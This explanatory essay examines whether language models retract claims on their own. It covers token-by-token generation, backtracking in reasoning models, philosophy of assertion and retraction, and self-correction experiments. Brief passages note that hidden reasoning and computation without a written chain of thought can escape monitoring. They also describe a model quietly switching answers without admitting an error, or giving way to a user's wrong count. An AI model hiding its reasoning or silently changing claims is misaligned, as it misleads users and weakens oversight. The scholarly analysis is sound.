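# Self-initiated retraction in language models: self-correction and backtracking without outside challenge

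## Ways a language model can revise what it has said

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes withdraw a claim they have just made although nobody has objected to it. Researchers study this behaviour under several names, including self-correction, backtracking and retraction. They examine answers, second attempts at answers, and the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer. The behaviour has practical value because models still state falsehoods fluently, and Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, point out that a model that admitted its errors unasked would spare its users some of the questioning. It also raises the philosophical question of whether a program that writes "wait, that's wrong" is doing the same thing as a person who takes back a claim in front of other people.

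Suppose someone asks a model how many prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that divide evenly only by 1 and themselves) lie between 20 and 40. The model lists 23, 27, 29, 31 and 37 and answers five. It then writes that 27 is 3 times 9 and corrects its answer to four. The text alone doesn't show what happens inside the model when it makes this correction, so finding out requires experiments.

### Writing one token at a time

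A language model reads and writes tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines as small units of data such as a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a step that *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) sets out formally. Software picks one token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt x and an output of T tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole output is a product of these steps:

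P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, and no later step can change an earlier one. Suppose, for illustration, that after "23" the model gives 29 a probability of 0.6 and 27 a probability of 0.3. It will then draw 27 three times in ten, and when it does, 27 becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a generated token as "irrevocably appended" and treats this as the main structural weakness of such systems, since an early error can spread through everything after it. In the primes example, the error soon spreads to the total, since a model that has listed five numbers would naturally give the total as five.

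The same paper measures a slip by the gap in log-probability between the token the model ranked highest and the token that was sampled. In the invented case, the gap is ln 0.6 − ln 0.3, or about 0.69. The gap is zero whenever the top-ranked token is sampled, whether or not it is correct. If the model ranked 29 highest and 27 was sampled by chance, a second look can correct the error using the preference the model already had. If the model ranked 27 highest, it needs new evidence, such as the fact that 27 is divisible by 3, before it will write anything different.

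*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* also holds that the model itself cannot roll an early error back. This is too strong, because the model can retract a claim even though it cannot delete the tokens that made it. An ordinary language model can correct an error only by adding text after it. For example, it cannot remove a mistaken 27, but it can write "27 is 3 times 9, so the answer is four", and those words then influence the rest of the text just as the mistake did.

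Every model has a maximum input length. When text exceeds it, the usual practice, according to *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, is to keep the most recent tokens and discard the oldest. This removes text because of its age, whether or not it is wrong. A model's "five" can drop out of the input this way, but the model can then no longer see the error to correct it.

Mainstream chatbots write by appending text, but researchers have built models that can also delete it. *SequenceMatch* (2023) added a backspace that works from the end of the text, because changing a token in the middle forces the model to recompute every token after it, while dropping the last few takes little computation. To remove 27 after reaching "five", such a model would also have to delete 29, 31, 37 and the total. *Reviser* (2026), an experimental model that writes by moving a cursor, used deletion in a way that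 was closer to fixing accidental repetition than to discovering that 27 is composite. Its self-correcting versions deleted something in 93 to 97 percent of their outputs. All except 15 of the 68,526 deletions removed the token typed just before, and the model nearly always typed a replacement immediately. When the researchers inserted a stray token copied from nearby, the model deleted it next about 80 percent of the time if it repeated one of the four tokens before it, and about 30 percent of the time if it did not.

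### Chain of thought and final answer

If a model cannot go back and change its answer, it helps to have room to make mistakes before the answer begins. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before the final answer it addresses to the user. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as early examples. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to working jotted down during a hard maths problem. A model can do only so much in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. A reasoning model can list the five candidates, try dividing each by 2, 3 and 5, discard 27, and only then begin its answer with "four".

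A language model produces its reasoning and its answer by the same token-by-token process. A marker in the text separates the two, and software treats the text on each side differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek told an early version of its model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The company then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and each one is scored. The score rewarded correct answers and correct use of the tags, but not the content of the reasoning. Partway through training, the model began to write things like "Wait, wait. Wait." in the middle of an algebra problem and work through the steps again. Backtracking is text in a chain of thought that abandons an earlier step or conclusion.

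Users seldom see such passages in full. OpenAI's 2025 specification described hidden chain-of-thought messages that are not shown to users or developers, except perhaps as a summary, partly because they may contain material that breaks the company's rules and partly for competitive reasons. (OpenAI has since reorganised the specification, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026.) According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default. Someone who asked about the primes would see "four" and perhaps a summary, which might not mention 27.

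The written reasoning doesn't contain everything either. A model might consider 27 and drop it within the computation behind a single token, and a study that counts written corrections will miss revisions like this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can work out more without any chain of thought. How far this has gone in deployed systems is disputed. Hashim describes press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model compute more between one written token and the next. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

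### Four places for the same correction

Three terms from the philosophy of language help distinguish these cases. An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true to an addressee and makes the speaker answerable for it. A commitment is the responsibility a speaker takes on by asserting, such as defending the claim if someone challenges it or giving it up if it fails. A retraction takes back an earlier assertion, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

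Engineers use "commitment" and "retraction" more loosely. In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, "causal commitment" means only that an appended token conditions the later ones. Yang and Jia define retraction as a model's immediate acknowledgment that its answer is wrong or fails to meet the request, whether or not a right answer follows. Their definition leaves open whether the model was ever answerable for the claim.

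The words "27 is 3 times 9, so the answer is four" can turn up in four positions, and their standing changes with each.

| Where the correction appears | What prompts it | Who sees "five" | Who might have relied on "five" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second pass over a finished answer | A standard instruction to check | Whoever runs the procedure | Usually nobody |
| The middle of an answer | Nothing outside the model | The user | The user, for a few seconds |
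| A hidden chain of thought | Nothing outside the model | The developer or its monitoring software, if anyone | Only the model's own later text |
| A later turn of the conversation | A new message about something else | The user | The user, and anyone the user has told |

Most experiments use the second pass, since it is easy to run thousands of times. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses two common versions. In the shorter one, the model answers and is then asked to revisit the question and its answer and give a revised response. In the longer one, the model writes a critique of its answer before revising it. The model gets the instruction whether its answer was right or wrong, so the instruction carries no information about 27. It can still prompt the model to change its answer. When Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic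 model, reconsider its clues in the word game Codenames, it changed the clue in about 99 percent of turns. A "four" given after such an instruction is therefore weaker evidence that the model caught an error than a "four" given unasked.

Yang and Jia call unasked corrections in the answer itself "spontaneous". They distinguish these from prompted corrections because users may never think to ask for a check. Chatbots commonly display text as the model produces it, so the wrong total, "five", appears on the screen before the model has produced the correction, "four". A user who stops reading at the first total, or a program that takes the first number it finds, gets the wrong answer.

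When a model corrects a wrong total in a hidden chain of thought, the user sees only the final answer, "four", with no sign that the model ever had another number. Only the tokens that came right after the mistake were based on it. The developer may keep the reasoning and search it for signs of misbehaviour, but the model did not address it to the developer as an answer.

A model can also correct an error in a later turn, after the user may have already relied on it. Suppose a model has told a user that there are five primes between 20 and 40, wrongly including 27, and the user then asks for their sum. The model starts to add, notes that 27 should not have been on the list, and gives 120 instead of 147. The user's question led the model back to the list but did not point out the error. By then, the user may have already submitted the wrong count as homework.

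How well a model can check its earlier turn depends partly on what the product includes in the model's input. Anthropic keeps the chains of thought from earlier turns in the input of its newer Claude models. Some older ones lose them as soon as the user sends another message, and must work from the visible reply alone. OpenAI lets developers insert "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote, so a model can end up apologising for a mistake it didn't make.

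### Intrinsic correction, outside help and giving way

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without outside feedback. Externally assisted correction uses outside help, and Stav and colleagues list retrieval, search, the results of running code, humans and other models as sources. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a paper on small language models, makes a similar distinction between the model's current knowledge and outside knowledge, tools and evaluation metrics. If a program tests five numbers the model gave and reports that 27 failed, the correction is externally assisted even though the model writes it. Such a result shows that the model can use a report of an error, but not that it could have found the error itself.

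Outside help can also be less obvious. An experimenter who asks for a second attempt only when the first answer was wrong is using the answer key to decide when the model should reconsider, and the model never has a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. Stav and colleagues note that, according to earlier critics, some published gains depended on such correctness labels. A model that chooses to run a primality test is a mixed case, since it starts the check itself but the evidence comes from elsewhere.

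When a model gives way to a user, the retraction is not self-initiated, because the user prompted it. If the user writes "27 isn't prime", the user has already made the correction and the model only has to agree. If the user writes "I count six", the model faces pressure without good evidence, and if it switches to six, it replaces one wrong answer with another.

A neutral check can be hard to distinguish from a challenge. "Are you sure?" is a neutral check when a script sends it after every answer, but it sounds like doubt when a person types it. The words are identical, and OpenAI observes that a model running inside a developer's application cannot know whether a human user is present.

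Research on self-initiated revision addresses three questions. The first is whether revision helps. Changing five to four is a helpful flip because it corrects a wrong answer, but a model that began with four could reconsider and wrongly include 27, which would be a harmful flip. A checking procedure that produces both is worth running only if the helpful flips outnumber the harmful ones. The second question is what drives the revision. The model may have some internal sign that 27 is wrong, or it may have learned that "wait" tends to appear at about this point in a solution, and the text looks the same either way. The third is whether the revision is a retraction at all. A model can retract "five" after a user has read it, but in a hidden chain of thought nobody was told "five", and it is disputed whether dropping 27 there withdraws an assertion or only changes a draft.

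## What philosophers say retracting an assertion requires

If a model writes "five" and then changes it to "four", whether it has retracted anything depends on what it did when it wrote "five". Speakers can take back only what they have already put forward, so philosophers who study retraction usually begin with assertion. Many describe asserting a claim as a way of becoming responsible for it.

### The commitment in an assertion

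Shapiro's *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* traces this idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who modeled assertion on the sworn affidavit. A person who signs an affidavit accepts bad consequences if the statement turns out to be false. Peirce thought every assertion carries a similar risk, though when the assertion is unsworn, the usual penalty is some loss of one's reputation for telling the truth.

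Shapiro thinks Peirce's account misses something. A detective who says "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty" has accepted a penalty for being wrong. If a colleague asks for the evidence, though, the detective can perhaps reply "just wait and you'll see". Someone who asserts outright that Smith is guilty owes the colleague a reason. Robert Brandom, a more recent American philosopher, builds that debt into his definition. In Shapiro's formulation, a speaker who asserts p creates two effects, which last until she retracts it:

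- If someone raises an appropriate challenge, she has to cite support for p, neutralise the challenge or retract.
- If a hearer repeats p and meets a challenge, the hearer can normally answer by citing her assertion, which passes the job of justifying p back to her.

On this account, a chatbot that asserted "five" would have to give the user its list of primes if asked. A pupil who copied the number into homework could tell the teacher that the chatbot said so, though that might not count for much.

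Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) helped revive an older tradition of treating debate as a game with rules. Hamblin gave each player a public, running list of commitments, and retracting a statement removes it from the list. The list need not match what the player privately thinks. Shapiro makes the same point about Peirce and Brandom, for whom commitment is a social status and not a mental state, so a liar is as committed as an honest speaker. Assertions still normally express belief, because few people would accept the burden of defending a claim they thought was false.

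Critics reply that people can assert things while refusing the burden. Shapiro gives the example of a speaker who says "I wouldn't put any stock in this claim if I were you" and then makes the claim. He answers that such a disclaimer need not cancel the commitment, though it may give hearers a reason not to rely on the speaker. Chatbot makers commonly display a standing warning that the product makes mistakes. By Shapiro's reasoning, the warning alone would not stop the chatbot's statements from being assertions.

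### What a retraction removes

Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!* defines retraction as a higher-order speech act, one that operates on another speech act. Its function is to end, from that moment on, the obligations and permissions that the earlier act created. It can't change the fact that they existed.

In *Nevermind*, Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024) show the limit of retraction with a short conversation. Shannon says that Albert should arrive in fifteen minutes, and Raymond offers to set the table. Shannon then says, "I take that back," because Albert has texted that work is keeping him. Raymond says he will set the table anyway. Shannon can't ask him why and add that she never said Albert was coming. Her retraction means that nobody can still demand that she defend her claim, but it doesn't change the fact that she made it or undo any effect it had on Raymond's mood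 or plans.

Egan (2023), in *Assertion, Retraction, and Communication*, explains why retracting an assertion looks like a separate act from asserting the opposite. An assertion narrows the range of possibilities that people in a conversation treat as open. If Shannon asserts that it is raining, she rules out the dry possibilities. If she then asserts that it is dry, she rules out the rainy ones too, and none are left. A retraction "unwinds" the effect of the earlier act, in Egan's word, so it has to widen the range again, which no further assertion can do.

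Undoing an assertion is difficult because people learn other things in the meantime. In an example from Bussière-Caraes and colleagues, Shannon says that it is raining, Albert fetches an umbrella and remarks that it is blue, and Shannon then looks outside and takes her claim back. Restoring the conversation to its earlier state would also erase the colour of the umbrella. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues instead propose going back to the point before the retracted claim and replaying everything said since, leaving out whatever depended on that claim. Suppose a model has written that 27 is prime, that 31 is prime, and that the total is therefore five. Once it withdraws the claim about 27, the replay keeps the claim about 31 and drops the total. Egan treats an assertion as a lasting constraint on the conversation, which a retraction lifts. He calls it an "open and complicated question" how the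 shared assumptions change after that.

Philosophers also disagree about when a retraction needs the audience's acceptance. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues treat every retraction as a proposal that hearers can refuse, as when someone tries to back out of a bet after seeing the weather forecast and the other party says "too late". Caponetto requires acceptance only for some acts, such as a knight's oath to a queen. For others, the audience only has to recognise what the speaker is doing.

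### Denying, correcting and silently changing one's mind

Caponetto distinguishes retracting from denying with a scene from the film *All About Eve*, in which a playwright assures his wife that he never promised a part to a young actress. The playwright is denying the promise, whereas retracting it would mean admitting that he had made it. Admitting to having said something is different from admitting fault. If Tom promises to come to dinner and his car then breaks down, someone who had told others that Tom was coming can take it back without having done anything wrong.

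Correcting, which Caponetto calls amendment, adjusts an earlier act and leaves part of it in force. She quotes a witness at the O.J. Simpson trial who said that a woman "clung on to me" and then, when the lawyer repeated the words, "Well, she collapsed on me." The witness still claimed that roughly the same event had happened. A model that changes "five" to "four" goes further, because nobody can remain committed to both totals.

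A speaker can also change their mind without saying so. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues imagine that Shannon never withdraws her claim about Albert. When someone asks an hour later where he is, she casually answers that he texted to say work was keeping him. She had stopped standing by her claim long before but had told nobody, and she risks no longer being seen as someone worth listening to. A chatbot does something similar if it tells a user there are five primes, wrongly counting 27, and later gives their correct sum, 120, without telling the user that the earlier count was wrong.

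Caponetto holds that nobody can retract in private. A person who has promised to meet a friend at the airport can't withdraw the promise by saying "I won't do it" while alone, because the friend is still entitled to expect a lift. Caponetto says the same of assertions, since the speaker owes reasons to the people who heard the claim.

Behaviour after a retraction also matters, but philosophers disagree about how much. Quill Kukla and Dan Steinberg describe a technology boss who takes back the claim that women make bad programmers but goes on hiring only men. They conclude that the retraction fails. Caponetto thinks it succeeds, because a reporter could no longer properly ask the boss for evidence that women program badly. She still considers it defective, because the hiring shows that the boss was insincere in saying "I was wrong".

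### Whether speakers must retract what is false

The philosopher John MacFarlane has proposed a strict rule, which Kneer and Marsili quote in *The truth about assertion and retraction*. A speaker must retract an earlier assertion if it, as used in its original context, is not true as assessed from the speaker's current context. The two contexts matter because MacFarlane thinks the truth of some claims depends on who is assessing them. As a boy, he told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. His tastes have since changed, and he says he would take the remark back if someone reminded him of it.

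Kneer and Marsili review experiments that put such cases to ordinary English speakers. In one, five-year-old John says fish sticks are delicious, and twenty years later he no longer likes them. His sister tells him either that his childhood remark was false or that he is required to take it back. Participants tended to disagree with each claim.

An earlier experiment by Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin seemed to favour MacFarlane. In it, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and an email then shows that he is in Berkeley. Participants did not think Sally had said anything false, yet they agreed that it would be appropriate for her to take it back. Kneer later repeated the study and asked some participants whether she was *required* to take it back. They did not think she was. A third group of researchers used a case in which someone calls a basketball player lousy and the player then wins an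 award. They found some agreement that the speaker needs to retract, and more when the setting was public than when it was private. Kneer and Marsili suspect that participants disapproved of insulting a good player for no reason.

These experiments count against MacFarlane's rule as a general account, but they are weaker evidence about plain factual mistakes. John's remark was true to his taste when he made it, and Sally's was reasonable given what she knew, whereas the claim that 27 is prime was false from the start. For factual errors, Kneer and Marsili rely more on studies in which people judged it permissible to assert something false on good evidence. They suggest that truth is the aim of assertion as scoring is the aim of a penalty kick. A player who misses has failed without breaking a rule, and a speaker who turns out to be wrong likewise has good reason to retract but no obligation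 to. Professional rules can be stricter. The American Bar Association's model rules, for example, require a lawyer to correct a false statement of material fact or law that the lawyer made earlier to a tribunal.

### Honest errors and the duty to go back

*Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) also uses the legal case for its formal treatment. A client asks a legal assistant how long they have to appeal a decision. Relying on an outdated rule, the assistant says 30 days, but later learns that the limit is 15.

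Their model has two steps. At step 0 the assistant believes the limit is 30 days and says so, which makes the statement honest and false. At step 1 the assistant believes it is 15. Nothing can unsay the first statement, so the only choice is whether to add a "disconfirm" message, which tells the client that the earlier claim is false. That option opens only if the assistant no longer believes the claim and thinks the client still finds it credible. Icard and colleagues then compare two rules of honesty:

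- **Honesty when speaking:** a speaker breaks the rule by asserting something they do not believe at that step.
- **Persistent honesty:** a speaker breaks the rule if they no longer believe an earlier assertion, think the addressee still finds it credible, and do not retract it.

Icard and colleagues prove that honesty when speaking never requires a speaker to retract an honest error. The first statement was honest at step 0, and a later change of belief can't turn it into a lie. A disconfirming message is also honest, since it is available only to a speaker who has stopped believing the claim, and silence adds no statement. The assistant therefore makes no dishonest statement whatever it does at step 1. Anyone who thinks it ought to speak up needs a further rule, so Icard and colleagues add persistent honesty.

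They also ask what a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would recommend. They give a missed deadline a value of −3 and work through the case twice, once with time left to appeal and once after the appeal period has ended.

| When the assistant learns the rule | Result of retracting | Result of silence | Does persistent honesty allow silence? | Does consequentialism allow silence? |
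|---|---|---|---|---|
| In time to appeal | 0 | −3 | No | No |
| Too late to appeal | −3 | −3 | No | Yes |

The consequentialist verdict in the late case depends on counting only the missed deadline. A client who learned of the mistake might still complain about the advice or stop trusting the assistant, and if either outcome counted at all, silence would again be the worse choice. The proof shows that training a model never to say what it disbelieves would not, by itself, oblige it to return to an earlier mistake. It doesn't show that anyone has a duty of persistent honesty, because Icard and colleagues assume that rule. Their model also takes the speaker's later beliefs as given, and a language model's later beliefs are hard to establish.

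### Whether a chatbot can retract at all

Caponetto distinguishes retraction from annulment, which declares that an act never took effect, as when a couple discover that the priest who married them was a fake. If chatbots can't assert, then a chatbot that writes "I take that back" has no assertion to retract.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think that chatbots assert. First, developers fine-tune them in ways that may give their output the function of being true or informative, and people use them because they are informative often enough. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as stating facts and telling stories. People who complain that a chatbot made something up assume it presented a falsehood as fact, and they don't complain if the user had asked for a story. Third, chatbots behave much as asserters do. They defend and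 explain their statements, mostly avoid contradicting themselves immediately, and often retract a statement when someone shows that it is unsupported.

Against this, Williams and Bayne set four objections:

- **Understanding:** a system that has learned only from text may not grasp what "red" or "sad" means.
- **Attitudes:** assertion seems to need a capacity for belief and intention. Ants that happen to trace a sentence in the sand assert nothing.
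- **Mentalizing:** on classic theories, a speaker intends the hearer to form a belief partly by recognising that very intention, and so must be able to think about other minds.
- **Norms:** a speaker can assert only if the rules of assertion apply to them.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn develop the objection about norms. In Williams and Bayne's account of their argument, a speaker can assert only if others can sanction it for breaking the rules. This requires that others keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track how reliable a chatbot is, and that training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to this. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates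 itself after people press a button enough times to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to complaints, but it seems odd to say that anyone has punished it. They think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it.

Williams and Bayne respond that most of these capacities come in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day has only part of what assertion requires, so they call her answer a proto-assertion. They think chatbots also make proto-assertions, but with a different mix of strengths. A model may partly understand "red" through its links to other words, as a blind person can. Some models also have internal states that resemble beliefs. In one study they cite, researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked whether statements were true, and shifting the activity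 along that direction made the model treat false statements as true. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, instead hold that asserting, like promising and betting, is something one either does or doesn't do.

Another suggestion is that the chatbot speaks for someone else, as a child does when her father sends her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne object that it is usually unclear whom a general-purpose chatbot would be speaking for. The idea fits better where an organisation has endorsed the output in advance, such as a police department that uses a system to issue traffic fines. The department then made the claim, and the system's "I was wrong" would retract it only if the system was also speaking for the department when it said so. Caponetto allows a representative to retract on behalf of a human organisation. Amnesty International, for example, withdrew an award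 from Aung San Suu Kyi in a letter signed by an official who was not in office when it gave her the award.

Commitment accounts can answer some of the objections. If commitment is a social status, a chatbot can be committed to "five" without having beliefs or theories about its users' minds. It needs a role in which people may ask it for reasons and cite what it says. The argument about sanctions is harder to answer, because Peirce's version defines commitment by a penalty. Brandom's version starts from the duty to answer challenges, which chatbots can at least perform, and users can stop trusting a chatbot whether or not it minds. Butlin and Viebahn would reply that a duty means little to something that loses nothing by failing to fulfill it.

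Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, challenges the belief-free view. Its defenders ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee reads it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing either way. Almotahari grants that a lack of beliefs might not settle whether models can assert, but he argues that models lack respect for their hearers, meaning a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person is trying to find out and to act accordingly. In a joint activity such as conversation, people owe this respect to anyone who shows it to them. Nobody owes it to present-day models, so the models can't have it, and without it they can't pass on knowledge as people do when they give their word. Almotahari says that reserving "assertion" for this kind of speech is partly a choice of terms. A commitment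 theorist could accept his conclusion about giving one's word and still hold that a chatbot's statements are assertions in a wider sense.

The dispute is unresolved, and much of it is about what to call the act. If Williams and Bayne are right, a chatbot only partly asserts its claims, and when it tells a user "I said five, but it's four", it retracts the first claim to about the same degree.

### Whether models connect assertion with belief

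The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are sensitive to this link between assertion and belief. They gave 12 models sentences of the form Moore described, built from 200 simple statements. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than flat contradictions, as people do.

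The models' judgments also depended on whether the speaker was asserting the sentence. In one version, a pupil reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it, which isn't odd because she never asserted it. This setting raised the models' acceptance by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. It raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

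Other results suggest that the models were applying a rule they had learned. Zheng and colleagues asked them which sentences a speaker would say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations a speaker might be in after saying the odd sentence. The answers often failed to match, and reasoning made the mismatch worse. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 percent of their reasoning texts. Most of the 12 models were small or medium-sized, so larger ones may do better. The sentences were also spoken by an imaginary person called Robin, and a model can judge Robin correctly whether or not its own statements express beliefs.

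### Conditions for a retraction

Caponetto's conditions, adapted to assertions and to the cases above, give a test for any passage that looks like a retraction:

1. The earlier words asserted the claim, at least in the partial sense that Williams and Bayne allow. They presented it as true to an addressee, which makes reasoning text that no user sees a hard case.
2. The same speaker, or someone speaking for the same organisation, produced both passages. A model that apologises for an "assistant" message a developer inserted has retracted nothing.
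3. The commitment is still in force, so the speaker has not already withdrawn the claim.
4. The later words give the claim up. Denying that one made it does not count, and neither does moving to a new answer without mentioning the old one.
5. The later words reach the people to whom the speaker owed the commitment, and those people can recognise them as taking the claim back.
6. The speaker means the retraction and acts on it afterwards. A model that withdraws 27 and then gives the sum of the primes as 147 has still retracted, in Caponetto's view, but defectively.

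## Experiments that ask a model to check its own answer

When researchers have a model check its own answers, they mostly compare its accuracy before and after the check, and do not measure whether it retracted anything. Since 2023 they have disagreed about whether this kind of intrinsic self-correction works, and much of the disagreement comes from how they set up the comparison.

### Early gains and the answer key

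In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model produces an output, is prompted for feedback on it, and then rewrites it using that feedback. The model can repeat this cycle up to four times, with all its earlier drafts and feedback in its input. The feedback prompts include examples that name a specific fault and a remedy, such as replacing a slow loop in a program with a formula.

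Madaan and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. Some of the largest gains came in tasks where judges chose the output they preferred. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies, for example, rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Mathematics scores barely changed. GPT-4 went from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, mathematics scores rose by more than five points.

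Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that the mathematics result was typical of reasoning tasks. They asked why a model that could correct its answer wouldn't give the right answer first. Other researchers had reported large gains in reasoning, so Huang and colleagues repeated those experiments in two ways. In one, software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

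| Model and test | First answer (% right) | Revised with answer key | One round without key | Two rounds without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

If revision stops once the answer matches the answer key, it cannot lower the score, and even a model that picked another option at random after each wrong answer would improve. The gains in that column are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

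Huang and colleagues found a different problem in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, which required text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. Madaan and colleagues' first prompt did not clearly tell ChatGPT to use all of them, and revision raised its coverage from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction to the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8 percent of the concepts, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

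Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found similar faults across the research published up to May 2024. They pointed out that researchers had treated several questions as one, though the questions need different experiments. A test of whether a model can improve its own work unaided has to start from the best first answer the model can give. A test of whether revision is a good use of computing power has to compare it with other uses of the same amount. Some of the *Self-Refine* prompts failed the first requirement badly, because they included examples with wrong labels when asking for the first answer and correct instructions when asking for the revision.

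A survey by Kamoi and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown reliable gains from prompting a model to correct itself on general tasks, though it allowed exceptions where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic. The survey also found that models could correct themselves after extensive training for the purpose.

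### Finding an error and fixing it

Checking an answer involves noticing that something is wrong, finding the mistake, and producing a better answer. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model, and marked the first mistaken step in each. In one solution, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Human annotators did the marking for four of the five tasks, and although they had no special expertise, they agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

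Language models did much worse. GPT-4 scored best overall, but it identified the step with the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9 percent of cases. When the models examined every step separately and wrote out their reasoning each time, they became considerably worse at recognising solutions that had no mistakes. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. For example, if a model wrongly objected to 5 percent of correct steps, and its objections were independent, it would find fault with about 40 percent of correct ten-step solutions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

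Tyen and colleagues tested whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake when given its location. Software removed the faulty step and everything after it. The model then rewrote that step, with some randomness, up to eight times until it produced something different, and finished the solution. In a task about tracking objects that people swap with one another, this corrected 43.9 percent of the wrong answers. Choosing the location at random still corrected 20.4 percent, because the model had another try.

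This result may not fully apply to self-correction, because GPT-4 was looking for PaLM 2's mistakes, not its own, and marking a mistake's location also reveals that there is one to fix. But later work also suggests that finding errors is hard. The 2025 paper *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when given a correct solution.

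Models can also have trouble correcting an error after it has been identified. *More Yap Less Meaning* tested small models by showing them the right answers to questions they had got wrong. Each model had to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then try the question again using only the hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. Even with access to the right answers, the models mostly failed to write hints that led them to those answers.

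### The arithmetic of a second pass

Whether a check is worth running also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Suppose a model answers N questions and gets a share a of them right. A second pass then repairs a share r of the wrong answers, the recovery rate, and spoils a share h of the right ones, the harm rate. The model had (1 − a)N wrong answers, so it gains (1 − a)N × r right ones. It had aN right answers, so it loses aN × h of them. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by N gives an identity that Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses to analyse revision:

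change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Take a recovery rate of 40 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent, which sounds like a good bargain. A model that starts at 60 percent accuracy gains 13 points:

0.40 × 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.16 − 0.03 = 0.13

A model that starts at 95 percent loses 2.75 points:

0.05 × 0.40 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.02 − 0.0475 = −0.0275

Checking leaves accuracy unchanged when (1 − a) × r = a × h, where a is the model's initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Solving for a gives r / (r + h). With r = 0.40 and h = 0.05, that is about 89 percent. A model that starts above this level loses accuracy by checking, even though it corrects wrong answers at eight times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

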